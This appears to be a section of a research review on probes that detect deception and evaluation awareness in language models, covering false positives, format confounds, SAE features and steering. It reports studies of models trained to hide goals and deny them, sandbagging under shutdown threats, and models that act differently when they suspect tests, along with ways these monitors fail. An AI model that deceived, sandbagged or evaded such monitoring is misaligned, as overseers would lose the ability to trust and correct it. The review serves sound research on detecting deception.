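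Gupta and colleagues tested two of the original Llama probes on falsehoods that shouldn't mislead anyone. One was trained on pairs of instructions and the other on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. The researchers labelled every reply honest, so any reply a probe flagged as deceptive counted as a false positive.

| Task | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, counterfactuals, reciting a scripted lie | 87–100% for both probes |
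| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | Below 36% for both probes |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the instruction-pair probe |

In one recital, the model plays an actor rehearsing the part of a student with a late essay and recites the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." The recited lines came from the role-play data, where they counted as lies. A probe for deceptive intent should distinguish lying from reciting the same line, but these probes flagged nearly all the recitals as deceptive. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, to false content or to text about deception. The recital prompt also contains the phrase "fabricated excuse", which might be enough to trigger a probe that responds to the topic of deception.

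False content alone doesn't explain the results, because a translated lie is still false. But the design may partly explain the low rates. In the published examples of translation and paraphrase, the model adds honest comments about its own work, which lower the average score. In the published alien example, the reply correctly names Russia as the largest country, so some alien replies may have contained no falsehood. The tests cover two probes on one model, and Gupta and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to other kinds of probe.

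### Falsehoods told in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count the same kind of reply the other way. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says consistently as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. A flat-earther's claims are then lies even when the model is only playing the part, because the user receives the same misinformation either way. An alarm about a medieval peasant is a mistake in Gupta and colleagues' test and a success in this one, so researchers can't compare the two sets of results directly.

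The team collected 8,916 replies from three models, half of them in the voice of 15 characters such as a Ptolemaic astronomer and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They then tested eight earlier probes. The first test compared each character's false answers with the correct answers the model gave as an assistant. In that test, the system prompt alone was enough to identify the false answers, so the second test placed both answers after the character's prompt.

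A third test checked whether the probe could distinguish truthfulness from obedience. For example, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 and tells the model to put the answer in square brackets. The probe must rank "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting instruction, as more truthful than "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for some of the earlier probes and for a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained. DolusChat, a dataset by Cundy and Gleave, contains truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompts.

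| Probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.032 means that the probe nearly always ranked the wrong answer that followed the instruction as more truthful. It reliably tracked something, probably compliance with the instruction. Only one earlier probe scored above 0.5 on this test. It came from the single question "Are you being deceptive?", and it scored only 0.196 when the prompts were separate.

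The new probe is also linear, but its training data adds questions with system prompts that require a wrong answer, so the model can't both obey and tell the truth. A perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The 0.976 is better evidence because the training data contained no such characters, and the new probe scored at least 0.900 on both character tests in all three models. The information was therefore available to a linear probe, but most of the earlier training sets produced probes that tracked something else.

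That information is closer to truth than to intent. The new probe would probably flag an actor's scripted lie and miss a misleading but true statement. It may not separate truth from common belief, because the questions have well-known answers. There are probably other confounders. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

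### One direction or several

To find out what makes a probe succeed, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, layers and choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. The researchers take this as a sign that the probes capture intent, since changing the facts changes only the content of the replies. But the two classes in training differ only in their instructions, so the instructions would matter most even if the probes had learned a style or a role instead. The researchers' standard probe also flagged both fiction and a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson as deceptive.

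They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception. Using the best of the resulting probes for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, while the best single probe reached 0.721. The 0.797 is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset using the same data that produced its score. On artificial data with a known kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the three best probes in only 8.

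Many of the 16 probes gave similar scores to the same replies. The researchers sorted them into clusters by correlation:

| Kinds of deception in the instructions | Correlation within the cluster |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, lying under pressure | 0.53 |
| Backstabbing, hoax, pretence | 0.59 |
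| Counterfeiting | – |

Seven control probes, for harmless behaviour such as joking, formed a fifth cluster. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the model has a small number of directions for deceptive intent. Correlated scores don't establish this, because they depend on how the activations vary as well as on the directions. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between two linear probes is

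$$\rho = \frac{w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_1)(w_2^\top\Sigma\,w_2)}}$$

Suppose there are only two dimensions, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Probes with weights (0.3, 0.95) and (0.3, −0.95) point in roughly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.82, but their scores correlate at +0.82. Both scores depend mostly on the first dimension, which could be something as ordinary as the topic.

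*Caught in the Act* (2025) uses a more direct way of counting. After training a probe, the researchers remove its direction from every activation,

$$x' = x - \frac{w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

and train another probe on what is left, repeating this for as long as the new probes can still separate the classes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, cite the work among the evidence that models may represent deception along many directions at once. The procedure counts directions that predict the label, though. Once the first is gone, the next probe may use a difference in topic or tone.

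In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) examined individual SAE features as models answered whether simple statements were true or false under honest, neutral and dishonest instructions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 97% of plain affirmative statements correctly under the honest instruction and 10% under the dishonest one. The average SAE features were almost the same for the honest and neutral instructions, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, but changed sharply under the dishonest instruction, mostly between layers 10 and 16. A few features nearly switched on or off, including one in layer 16 that was active almost only under the honest instruction.

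The dishonest prompt calls the model "dishonest", tells it to "be deceptive" and asks for an incorrect assessment. The features could be responding to those words or to the task of giving the opposite answer. Long and colleagues could distinguish these possibilities by adding one prompt that asks for wrong answers as part of an open game and another that mentions dishonesty but asks for correct answers.

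They also found that probes could predict the model's answer under all three instructions. From this they infer that the model keeps the facts intact and changes its answer late in the computation. However, they trained a separate probe for each instruction, and when a model reverses its answers, a probe can predict them from either the truth or the planned answer. Applying the honest-instruction probe to the dishonest prompts would show which one it follows.

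In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) asked whether SAE features make deception easier to detect than raw activations do. They used layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B and an SAE with 131,072 features, and trained logistic probes on 1,000 DolusChat examples. To estimate the best achievable result, they also trained probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half. These probes read the model's activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?"

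| Lie in the test set | Raw, trained on DolusChat | SAE, trained on DolusChat | Raw, trained on the test set | SAE, trained on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Giving wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

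The SAE features did about as well as the raw activations or slightly worse. We can learn little from this comparison with DolusChat training, because both were near or below chance on three of the four sets. The right-hand columns are more useful because they show that where a probe could separate lies from honest replies, the SAE had kept nearly all the information required. But the probe could combine all 131,072 features, so the result doesn't show that any single feature represented deception.

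### Comparing a probe with the text alone

Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on their test datasets, and these probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. These scores show that honest and deceptive replies differ, but the difference could lie in their wording. The natural control is a classifier trained on only the text of the same examples, with the same labels. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score can be explained without assuming that it found anything more abstract than words.

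Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, made this comparison for a task unrelated to lying. They used probes on a model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether a request would require outside information, whether it would require further processing such as arithmetic, and whether it would require a change to the world such as a booking. A prediction counted as correct only if all three parts were right, which would happen 12.5% of the time with random guessing.

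The researchers also wrote 220 requests with misleading cues. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look up live data, and then states the number of cables that the user asks about. These are the accuracies with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Classifier | 920 ordinary requests | 220 misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Words and word pairs | 83.26% | 38.64% |
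| Words and short character sequences | 85.98% | 35.91% |
| Sentence embeddings from another model | 84.13% | 37.27% |

The probe's score of 94% is not strong evidence of an abstract representation on its own, because a classifier that uses words and fragments of words gets 86% of the way to a perfect score. The misleading requests are a better test because their obvious words point to the wrong answer. All the classifiers did worse on these requests, so the probe was using surface cues too, but it still beat the best text classifier by about 22 percentage points. Probes on three other models did similarly well. These results are good evidence that a probe can pick up more than simple word patterns.

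For deception, the text classifier would need the same input as the model. In the instruction-pair data, the replies are identical under both instructions, so a classifier given only the replies could do no better than chance. If a probe beat that classifier, the result would show only that activations carry information from earlier in the conversation. A classifier also given the instructions could get every example right from the word "deceptive".

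The strength of the text classifier that a probe is compared with also matters. A model computes its activations from text, so a powerful enough classifier with knowledge of the model could in principle match any probe. Comparing the probe with a word-count classifier tests whether simple patterns are enough to match it, while comparing it with a capable language model, such as the GPT-4o classifier in *Caught in the Act*, tests whether it adds anything to a careful reading of the text.

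### The same denial from two models

When different models write the same words, as the three Slugmasters do, a reader can't tell from the text alone whether a reply is a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested such a case with models that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Their probes detect statements that the model believes are false. The probes aren't meant to detect intent or true statements that mislead.

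For training, they built FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 conversations in which the text itself shows which replies are false, for example because a reply contradicts an earlier tool result. They then asked each of eight models, all versions of Qwen3.6-27B, about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. They removed the written reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?"

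In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal, but only one was lying. The probe separated the false denials from the honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Across the eight models, it scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that hid the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. Seven of the eight came from Cooney's study, in which detectors had largely failed, so that failure doesn't show that the models lacked a usable signal.

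Fine-tuning might leave traces of a goal in the activations whether or not the model is lying about it. But the probe's training data contained no such goals, so the probe is unlikely to have learned to detect those traces. The test cases were also fairly clear, because the researchers kept only the lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's written reasoning and the honest denials that it didn't flag.

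A much simpler method did about as well. After the added question, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie:

$$r = \log p(\text{admits}) - \log p(\text{denies})$$

The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this measure and 0.908 for the probe. So the models' next-token probabilities carried much of the same information as the probe, even though the replies were denials. Auditors who can see those probabilities may not need the probe for cases like these.

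One of the models promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. When it falsely denied this goal to them, the probe flagged 94% of the denials, with a false positive rate of 2%. When the system prompt described a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of denials of the same goal, so an auditor who tested only that setting would have missed it. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may, in a sense, not believe it has the goal when it is talking to free users.

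### From a probe to a nameable feature

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that separates the two classes. Good controls can narrow down what that information is, but they don't show that the probe corresponds to a feature for deception. A "deception probe" gets its name from the labels researchers gave the training examples.

An SAE shows how far a probe can be from any single feature. If the SAE rebuilds an activation as $\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$, a linear probe's score on it is

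$$w\cdot\hat{x} + c = (w\cdot b + c) + \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

Each active feature contributes to the probe's score. If one feature accounts for most of the difference in score between lies and honest replies, it is a good candidate for a deception label. The summed score can also separate lies from honest replies well when no single feature does.

Suppose 100 independent features are each 0.2 standard deviations more active on lies than on true statements, and their values are normally distributed with equal spread. The AUROC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $d$ is the difference between the two means, in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One feature alone has an AUROC of 0.56. Adding all 100 with equal weight raises $d$ to $0.2\sqrt{100} = 2$ and the AUROC to 0.92. An explainer could label each feature accurately, as "formal business correspondence"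 or "first-person denials", without mentioning deception.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' result on the two models is even harder to connect to a feature. The probe was a small transformer that combined input from several tokens and six layers, so it had no single direction to break down in this way.

The features that Long and colleagues found are better candidates because each one separates honest from dishonest instructions by itself. Researchers should label them "deception" only if they stay inactive when a model recites a scripted lie or gives wrong answers in a game that everyone understands.

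## Experiments on evaluation awareness

To label a statement as a lie, researchers have to know what the model represents as true. Similarly, to label evaluation awareness, they have to know whether the model takes a prompt to be a test. Labels based on a prompt's source seem easier to get, because researchers know which prompts came from a benchmark and which came from ordinary users. These labels can be wrong, however, because a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and a curious user may write something that looks exactly like a test.

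Evaluation awareness is still the best-studied part of situational awareness. Evidence on whether models know about their own training comes mainly from what they write about themselves. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarises three such studies. Betley and colleagues found that models can describe habits they picked up in fine-tuning. Vaugrante and colleagues found that models rated themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning had made them misaligned, and that the ratings shifted again after realignment. Shen and colleagues trained models with backdoors (hidden triggers for unusual behaviour) to state their own triggers. These studies tested only outputs, so they don't show whether any feature or direction carries the knowledge. It is also unclear whether any feature or direction carries a model's knowledge that it is a model, since the feature that Templeton's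 team found may only follow stories about self-aware machines.

### Mean-difference probes

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for evaluation awareness in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. Their probes are simpler than the ones most deception researchers use. For each layer $\ell$, they average the activations on one set of examples and subtract the average on a contrasting set:

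$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_\ell(x_i^{\text{test}}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_\ell(x_i^{\text{deploy}})$$

A new prompt's score is the average over its tokens of the activation's dot product with $v_\ell$, after rescaling $v_\ell$ to length 1.

The researchers had 480 probes, one for each combination of six sets of contrasting examples and 80 layers. For each set, they kept the probe with the highest AUROC on a part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) made up of 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment. These six probes scored between 0.642 and 0.829. For later experiments, the researchers chose a probe from layer 23 that scored 0.816 and did best on other datasets.

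That probe's examples are about 200 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each answered "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other, rather than test prompts and deployment prompts. Another of the six probes scored 0.795, even though it came from true-or-false questions about general facts that didn't mention tests. Questions about evaluation may therefore not capture awareness any better than a contrast between benchmarks and chats.

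The SAD prompts may be easy to separate. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on word counts alone and got an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out SAD prompts. Words such as "choice" predicted testing, while "write" and "message" predicted deployment. The comparison with the probe isn't quite fair, because only the classifier was trained on SAD labels. Still, the result shows that a direction related to format or wording could score well without carrying any information about evaluation.

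Nguyen and colleagues included some controls. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598, and random directions 0.517. But they tested random directions only at the layer they had chosen, whereas the probe's score was the best from 80 layers on the same prompts.

The probe also classified most prompts from existing deception tests as test-like, including all of the insider-trading prompts and 94% of the sandbagging prompts. The researchers took this as a sign that such tests look artificial to models. The lowest share was 37%, for a set of short scenarios that give the model a reason to lie.

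The steering results were weak. The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, on which the model normally got 58.6% right. When the prompt warned that a competent model would be shut down and told it to get as many answers wrong as possible, accuracy fell to 15.6%. They measured how much of the loss an intervention recovered:

$$R = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6}{58.6 - 15.6}$$

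Steering with the probes recovered less than 5%. A sentence telling the model that it was now deployed and needn't worry about a shutdown recovered 83%. SAE features recovered at most about 25%.

Steering SAE features could have achieved nearly all of its effect by scrambling the model's answers. The questions have four options, so random guessing would get 25% right, which counts as a recovery of $9.4/43$, or 22%. One of the better features, labelled as Japanese emoticons, recovered almost 22%. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that steering may only have added noise. They also suspect that the model didn't use its representation of evaluation to sandbag, which is plausible because its prompt included an order to fail.

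### Does the signal grow with model size?

In September 2025, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same yes-or-no contrast to 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters. They measured each model by its best layer's distance from chance:

$$\max_\ell \,\lvert \mathrm{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5 \rvert$$

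The measure scores a probe that ranks prompts backwards as highly as one that ranks them correctly. The researchers reported that the measure follows a power law, growing in proportion to a fixed power of model size, and suggested using this relationship to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

The paper gives neither the exponent of its curve nor any measure of how well the curve fits. Using the released scores, Noël calculated a correlation of 0.60 between score and model size, so size accounts for about 36% of the variation in scores. After a correction for picking the best of many layers, the correlation was 0.56. The trend is real but a poor basis for forecasts. The full sample is also unclear, since the paper names only ten of its models. It excludes the Qwen family, whose scores didn't rise with size, because of reports that those models had trained on benchmark questions.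 GPT-OSS-20B's score depended heavily on the chat template used.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) found a different pattern in 11 models, including Qwen. As model size increased within a family, scores rose and fell irregularly or declined.

Noël's experiments suggest why the two studies could disagree. He tested four Qwen2.5 models with six introductions that present a prompt as an evaluation and six that present it as deployment. Each of the 36 evaluation-deployment pairs gives a mean-difference probe, and the task text is always the same. The correlation between probe score and model size was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, and ranged from −0.99 to 0.94. Changing only the deployment wording moved the correlation from 0.94 to −0.82.

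Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slopes were stable when Noël recalculated them on separate halves of the test prompts, and two other model families also had both positive and negative slopes. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Most researchers use one wording, but Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine wordings, assuming the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

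### Separating format from context

Benchmark questions usually have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, while requests to a chatbot usually don't. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (March 2026), Devbunova tested Llama 3.1 8B in a way that separated a text's layout from whether it came from a benchmark or a user. She took questions from three benchmarks and real user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and matched the two sets for length. She then had another model rewrite suitable user requests as benchmark questions, without saying that they were part of a test. For casual text from an evaluation, she used the opening lines of conversations in MuTual, a dialogue benchmark.

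The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, while the paired probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24. Results at other layers were similar.

| Prompts | Origin | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
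| Opening lines from MuTual | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten user requests | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's mistakes are consistent with its training data. Suppose the probe's score is $\alpha f + \beta c$, where $f$ is 1 for benchmark format and −1 for casual format, and $c$ is 1 for evaluation and −1 for deployment. In the standard training data $f$ always equals $c$, so the score is $(\alpha+\beta)f$ and the data don't determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately. A rewritten user request has $f = 1$ and $c = -1$, so its score is $\alpha - \beta$. The probe classified nearly all of these requests as evaluation, so $\alpha$ must be larger than $\beta$, which means format outweighs context whenever the two conflict.

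Devbunova also tested user requests written in a formal, academic tone but without the benchmark layout. The probe almost never classified them as evaluation, so it wasn't following style. Some rewrites accidentally contained answers, and removing these raised the share classified as evaluation from 55–70% to about 94%.

She concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying context. The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because she tested the probe on held-out prompts from the same four sources. Both kinds of deployment prompt came from ShareGPT, so the probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT's topics. It could also have used length, since the MuTual lines are shorter than the other prompts. The MuTual lines are also openings of casual dialogue, which give a model little reason to think it is being tested, so a probe for awareness arguably shouldn't flag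 100% of them.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, reused Devbunova's prompts and got a better estimate of how much signal remains. They tested ten Gemma models with yes-or-no probes like Nguyen's. The probes they used had not been trained on any of the four sources. The best layers had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.75, but the average over all layers was close to chance, so some of the signal in the best layers comes from choosing them after seeing the results.

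They also report that a probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 when they rewrote the SAD prompts, and they argue that the signal therefore doesn't depend on format. But the rewrites in their appendix only add text before or after the original prompt, so all the words that distinguish the two classes are still there.

### A model that marks suspected tests

None of these experiments had a record of whether the model itself classified each prompt as a test. Asking the model afterwards changes the input, and counting mentions of a test in its reasoning misses awareness that it doesn't express. In one pre-release audit, a Claude model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor but detected them more often when asked. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, therefore trained a model to leave a visible mark.

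The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about the X100, a fictional series of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The resulting model used the symbol, but it also discussed the symbol and the possibility of a test at length in its reasoning. The researchers then kept benchmark replies that contained the symbol and real user conversations that didn't, had another model delete the discussion of tests and symbols from the reasoning, and trained the fine-tuned model to prefer the edited versions.

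The table shows how often the mark appeared when the system prompt identified the model as an X100, with and without one more sentence.

| Prompts | X100 only | "Undergoing capability evaluation" | "Not currently being evaluated" | "Deployed" for a customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 98.3% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% | 61.0% |
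| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 7.6% |
| Simulated workplace dilemmas | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The mark can't depend on layout alone, since the MMLU questions have the same layout in every column. It also can't depend only on the presence of a word like "evaluated", which would not separate the second and third columns. In the last column, telling the model that it was deployed made little difference on MMLU, perhaps because a customer can also run tests. For this model, information that it is deployed is therefore different from information that it isn't being tested.

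The mark is a less complete label than the term "ground truth" implies. On the workplace dilemmas, it was almost always missing even when the model had been told about the evaluation, so its absence there is uninformative. It also captures one kind of suspicion much better than another. Where the original Qwen model remarked that a prompt resembled a test question, the trained model used the mark 72% of the time, compared with 17% elsewhere. Where the original model suspected that the user's purpose was to test it, the trained model used the mark 11% of the time, compared with 24% elsewhere.

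Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the mark from activations before it appeared. They built every method on the original model, so that none could learn what the mark meant. Four of their ten probes were mean differences between contrasting sentences, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They built the other six from places where the original model had started to write about being tested. They also used the Jacobian Lens, which converts an activation into scores for words in the vocabulary, and activation oracles, which answer questions about activations.

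The methods worked best at the assistant header, just before the model starts to reason. These are the AUROCs there for the best version of each method, along with the probe built from 16 contrasting pairs of sentences:

| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Contrasting sentences | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
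| Jacobian Lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

EvalAwareBench and Triggers consist of harmful requests with added hints that the model is being tested. The best probe was trained on remarks about test questions and remarks about the user's purpose. All four probes built from contrasting sentences scored below chance on WildChat, and their medians were between 0.45 and 0.56. A direction that separates explicit statements about evaluation therefore didn't transfer to cases where the model had to infer that it was being evaluated.

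The BBH scores should be set aside because every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the mark with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the median falls to 0.527 for the best probe, 0.657 for the Jacobian Lens and 0.562 for the oracle. Even these numbers are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same results to pick the best version of each method and the best position.

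Probes may also fail to predict the mark because of how the model learned to produce it. The second stage of training rewarded the model for marking benchmark replies and leaving real conversations unmarked, so it may have learned to use format as a shortcut, bypassing whatever the original model used to recognise tests. Probes built on the original model would then miss this shortcut. The effect of "not currently being evaluated" suggests that the model does not rely on format alone, but the study covers only one trained model.

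Steering with the contrasting-sentence direction did affect the mark. On HarmBench, pushing activations towards evaluation raised the rate of marks from 5% to 41%, and pushing them towards deployment lowered it to 0.2%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar mismatch with the same 16 pairs of sentences. In six models, probe scores correlated at less than 0.19 with how clearly the model's output mentioned being evaluated, and random directions did no worse in most of them. Yet steering four of the models raised the rating for such mentions by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

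These results are compatible, because steering can push an activation much further along a direction than ordinary prompts do. Steering may also make the topic of evaluation more prominent, which would make a model more likely to write about it. Nayan and colleagues found an effect that goes beyond topic. Steering Llama 3.1 8B at three layers at once changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random directions had no such effect. Steering towards evaluation made the model more compliant with harmful requests, whereas a model that behaves well because it thinks it is being observed would be expected to become less compliant.

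### Is benchmark format a rival explanation?

People recognise exams partly by their layout, and a model could do the same. If it sees four lettered options and infers that it is being tested, its belief is based on the format, so the two are not competing explanations. Devbunova's rewritten user requests look like test questions. The standard probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluation, which was incorrect given where they came from, but the model may have taken them for test questions.

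Nayan and colleagues' results give this reading some support. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B directly, it identified almost none of the deployment prompts in benchmark format as deployment, the same mistake the probe made. But this agreement would also occur if the model did not represent whether a prompt was a test until asked, and then classified it by format.

To tell these apart, researchers need prompts whose format should not match the model's belief about whether it is being tested. One could present a multiple-choice chemistry question alone, then again with a note from a chemist who wants to settle an argument with a colleague. Other prompts could have a casual format but an implausibly convenient plot, or discuss tests without being tests themselves. The table gives the expected readings for three kinds of direction.

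| Prompt | Follows benchmark format | Follows the topic of testing | Follows the model's belief that it is being tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry question alone | High | Low | High |
| Same question with the chemist's note | High | Low | Low |
| Casual request in an obviously staged scenario | Low | Low | High |
| Teacher asking for help to plan an exam | Low | High | Low |

The last column holds only if the model believes the chemist and recognizes that the staged scenario is staged. If the model treats the note as part of the test, which it might, a probe that correctly tracked belief would look like one that tracked format. The experiment therefore needs an independent sign of what the model believes, such as Donnelly's mark, but in a model that also produces the mark in staged scenarios. Researchers would then remove the direction from the activations. If the direction represents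 the belief, the mark should become rarer on both the bare question and the staged scenario, and the model should still be able to answer multiple-choice questions.

A token-pattern explanation would poorly describe a feature that passed this experiment. In ordinary documents, the feature would probably activate mostly on exam questions, because staged scenarios written for language models are rare there. The explanation "multiple-choice questions" would fit those passages and score well at distinguishing them from random text.

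Nobody has found such a feature, though the search has barely started. In a small pilot on Gemma 3 1B, Nayan and colleagues compared SAE features with their evaluation probe. The closest feature had a cosine of 0.198 with the probe's direction, so it accounts for only about 4% of that direction's squared length. Most of the top features promoted digits, capital letters or fragments of text. The one they could interpret had an average activation of 12.3 on real benchmark questions, 1.7 on user requests in benchmark format and 0.04 on the MuTual lines. The tokens most associated with it were "Statements" and words with similar meanings in Hindi and Spanish, so it may respond to a phrase common in benchmarks.

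## Explaining a feature by its effects on output

Some features mainly affect what the model writes next, so the text that activates them may have no clear theme. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a Gemma 2 feature that is active on the word "on" and certain verbs, in sentences about star surveys, tunnelling and planned research. These words have little in common, but the feature mainly makes the model continue with phrases such as "the basis of" or "based on". Parkhamchuk and Payne rejected some Delphi labels that had failed for this kind of reason.

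### Listing the words a feature promotes

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways to describe a feature by its output. The first, VocabProj, uses the way a model chooses its next token. Every token in the vocabulary has an output direction, and the model scores the token by how well the final activation matches that direction. VocabProj scores the feature's own output direction $d_i$ in the same way:

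$$s = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

Here $W_U$ has one row for each token, and LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its last step. An explainer then writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The method needs no text, but it skips every layer between the feature and the output. It works less well for features in early layers.

The second method, TokenChange, does include the later layers. The researchers run the model on 32 random passages, once normally and once with the feature clamped to a high value $m$, and average the change in each token's score $\ell_v$ over all $N$ positions:

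$$\Delta_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\big[\ell_v(p \mid f_i = m) - \ell_v(p)\big]$$

The explainer receives the 20 tokens at the top of this ranking and the 20 at the bottom.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, the researchers separately amplify the feature and two random ones while the model being studied writes. A judge then picks which of the three sets of texts matches the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

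For SAE features in Gemma 2's residual stream, descriptions based on activating text passed the input test about 57% of the time but the output test only 49%. VocabProj descriptions passed the output test 57% of the time, and TokenChange descriptions 55%. Descriptions based on both activating passages and promoted tokens passed the input test 67% of the time. Combined descriptions for Gemma 2 beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

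Input and output evidence can complement each other. One feature was active on text about business competition and promoted words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers compared input and output descriptions for 100 features where both had passed their tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and unrelated for 13. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 the output description was a more general version of the input one.

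A clear input pattern doesn't guarantee a useful effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that activates strongly on "primary". Amplifying it made the model repeat "school", apparently to complete the phrase "primary school".

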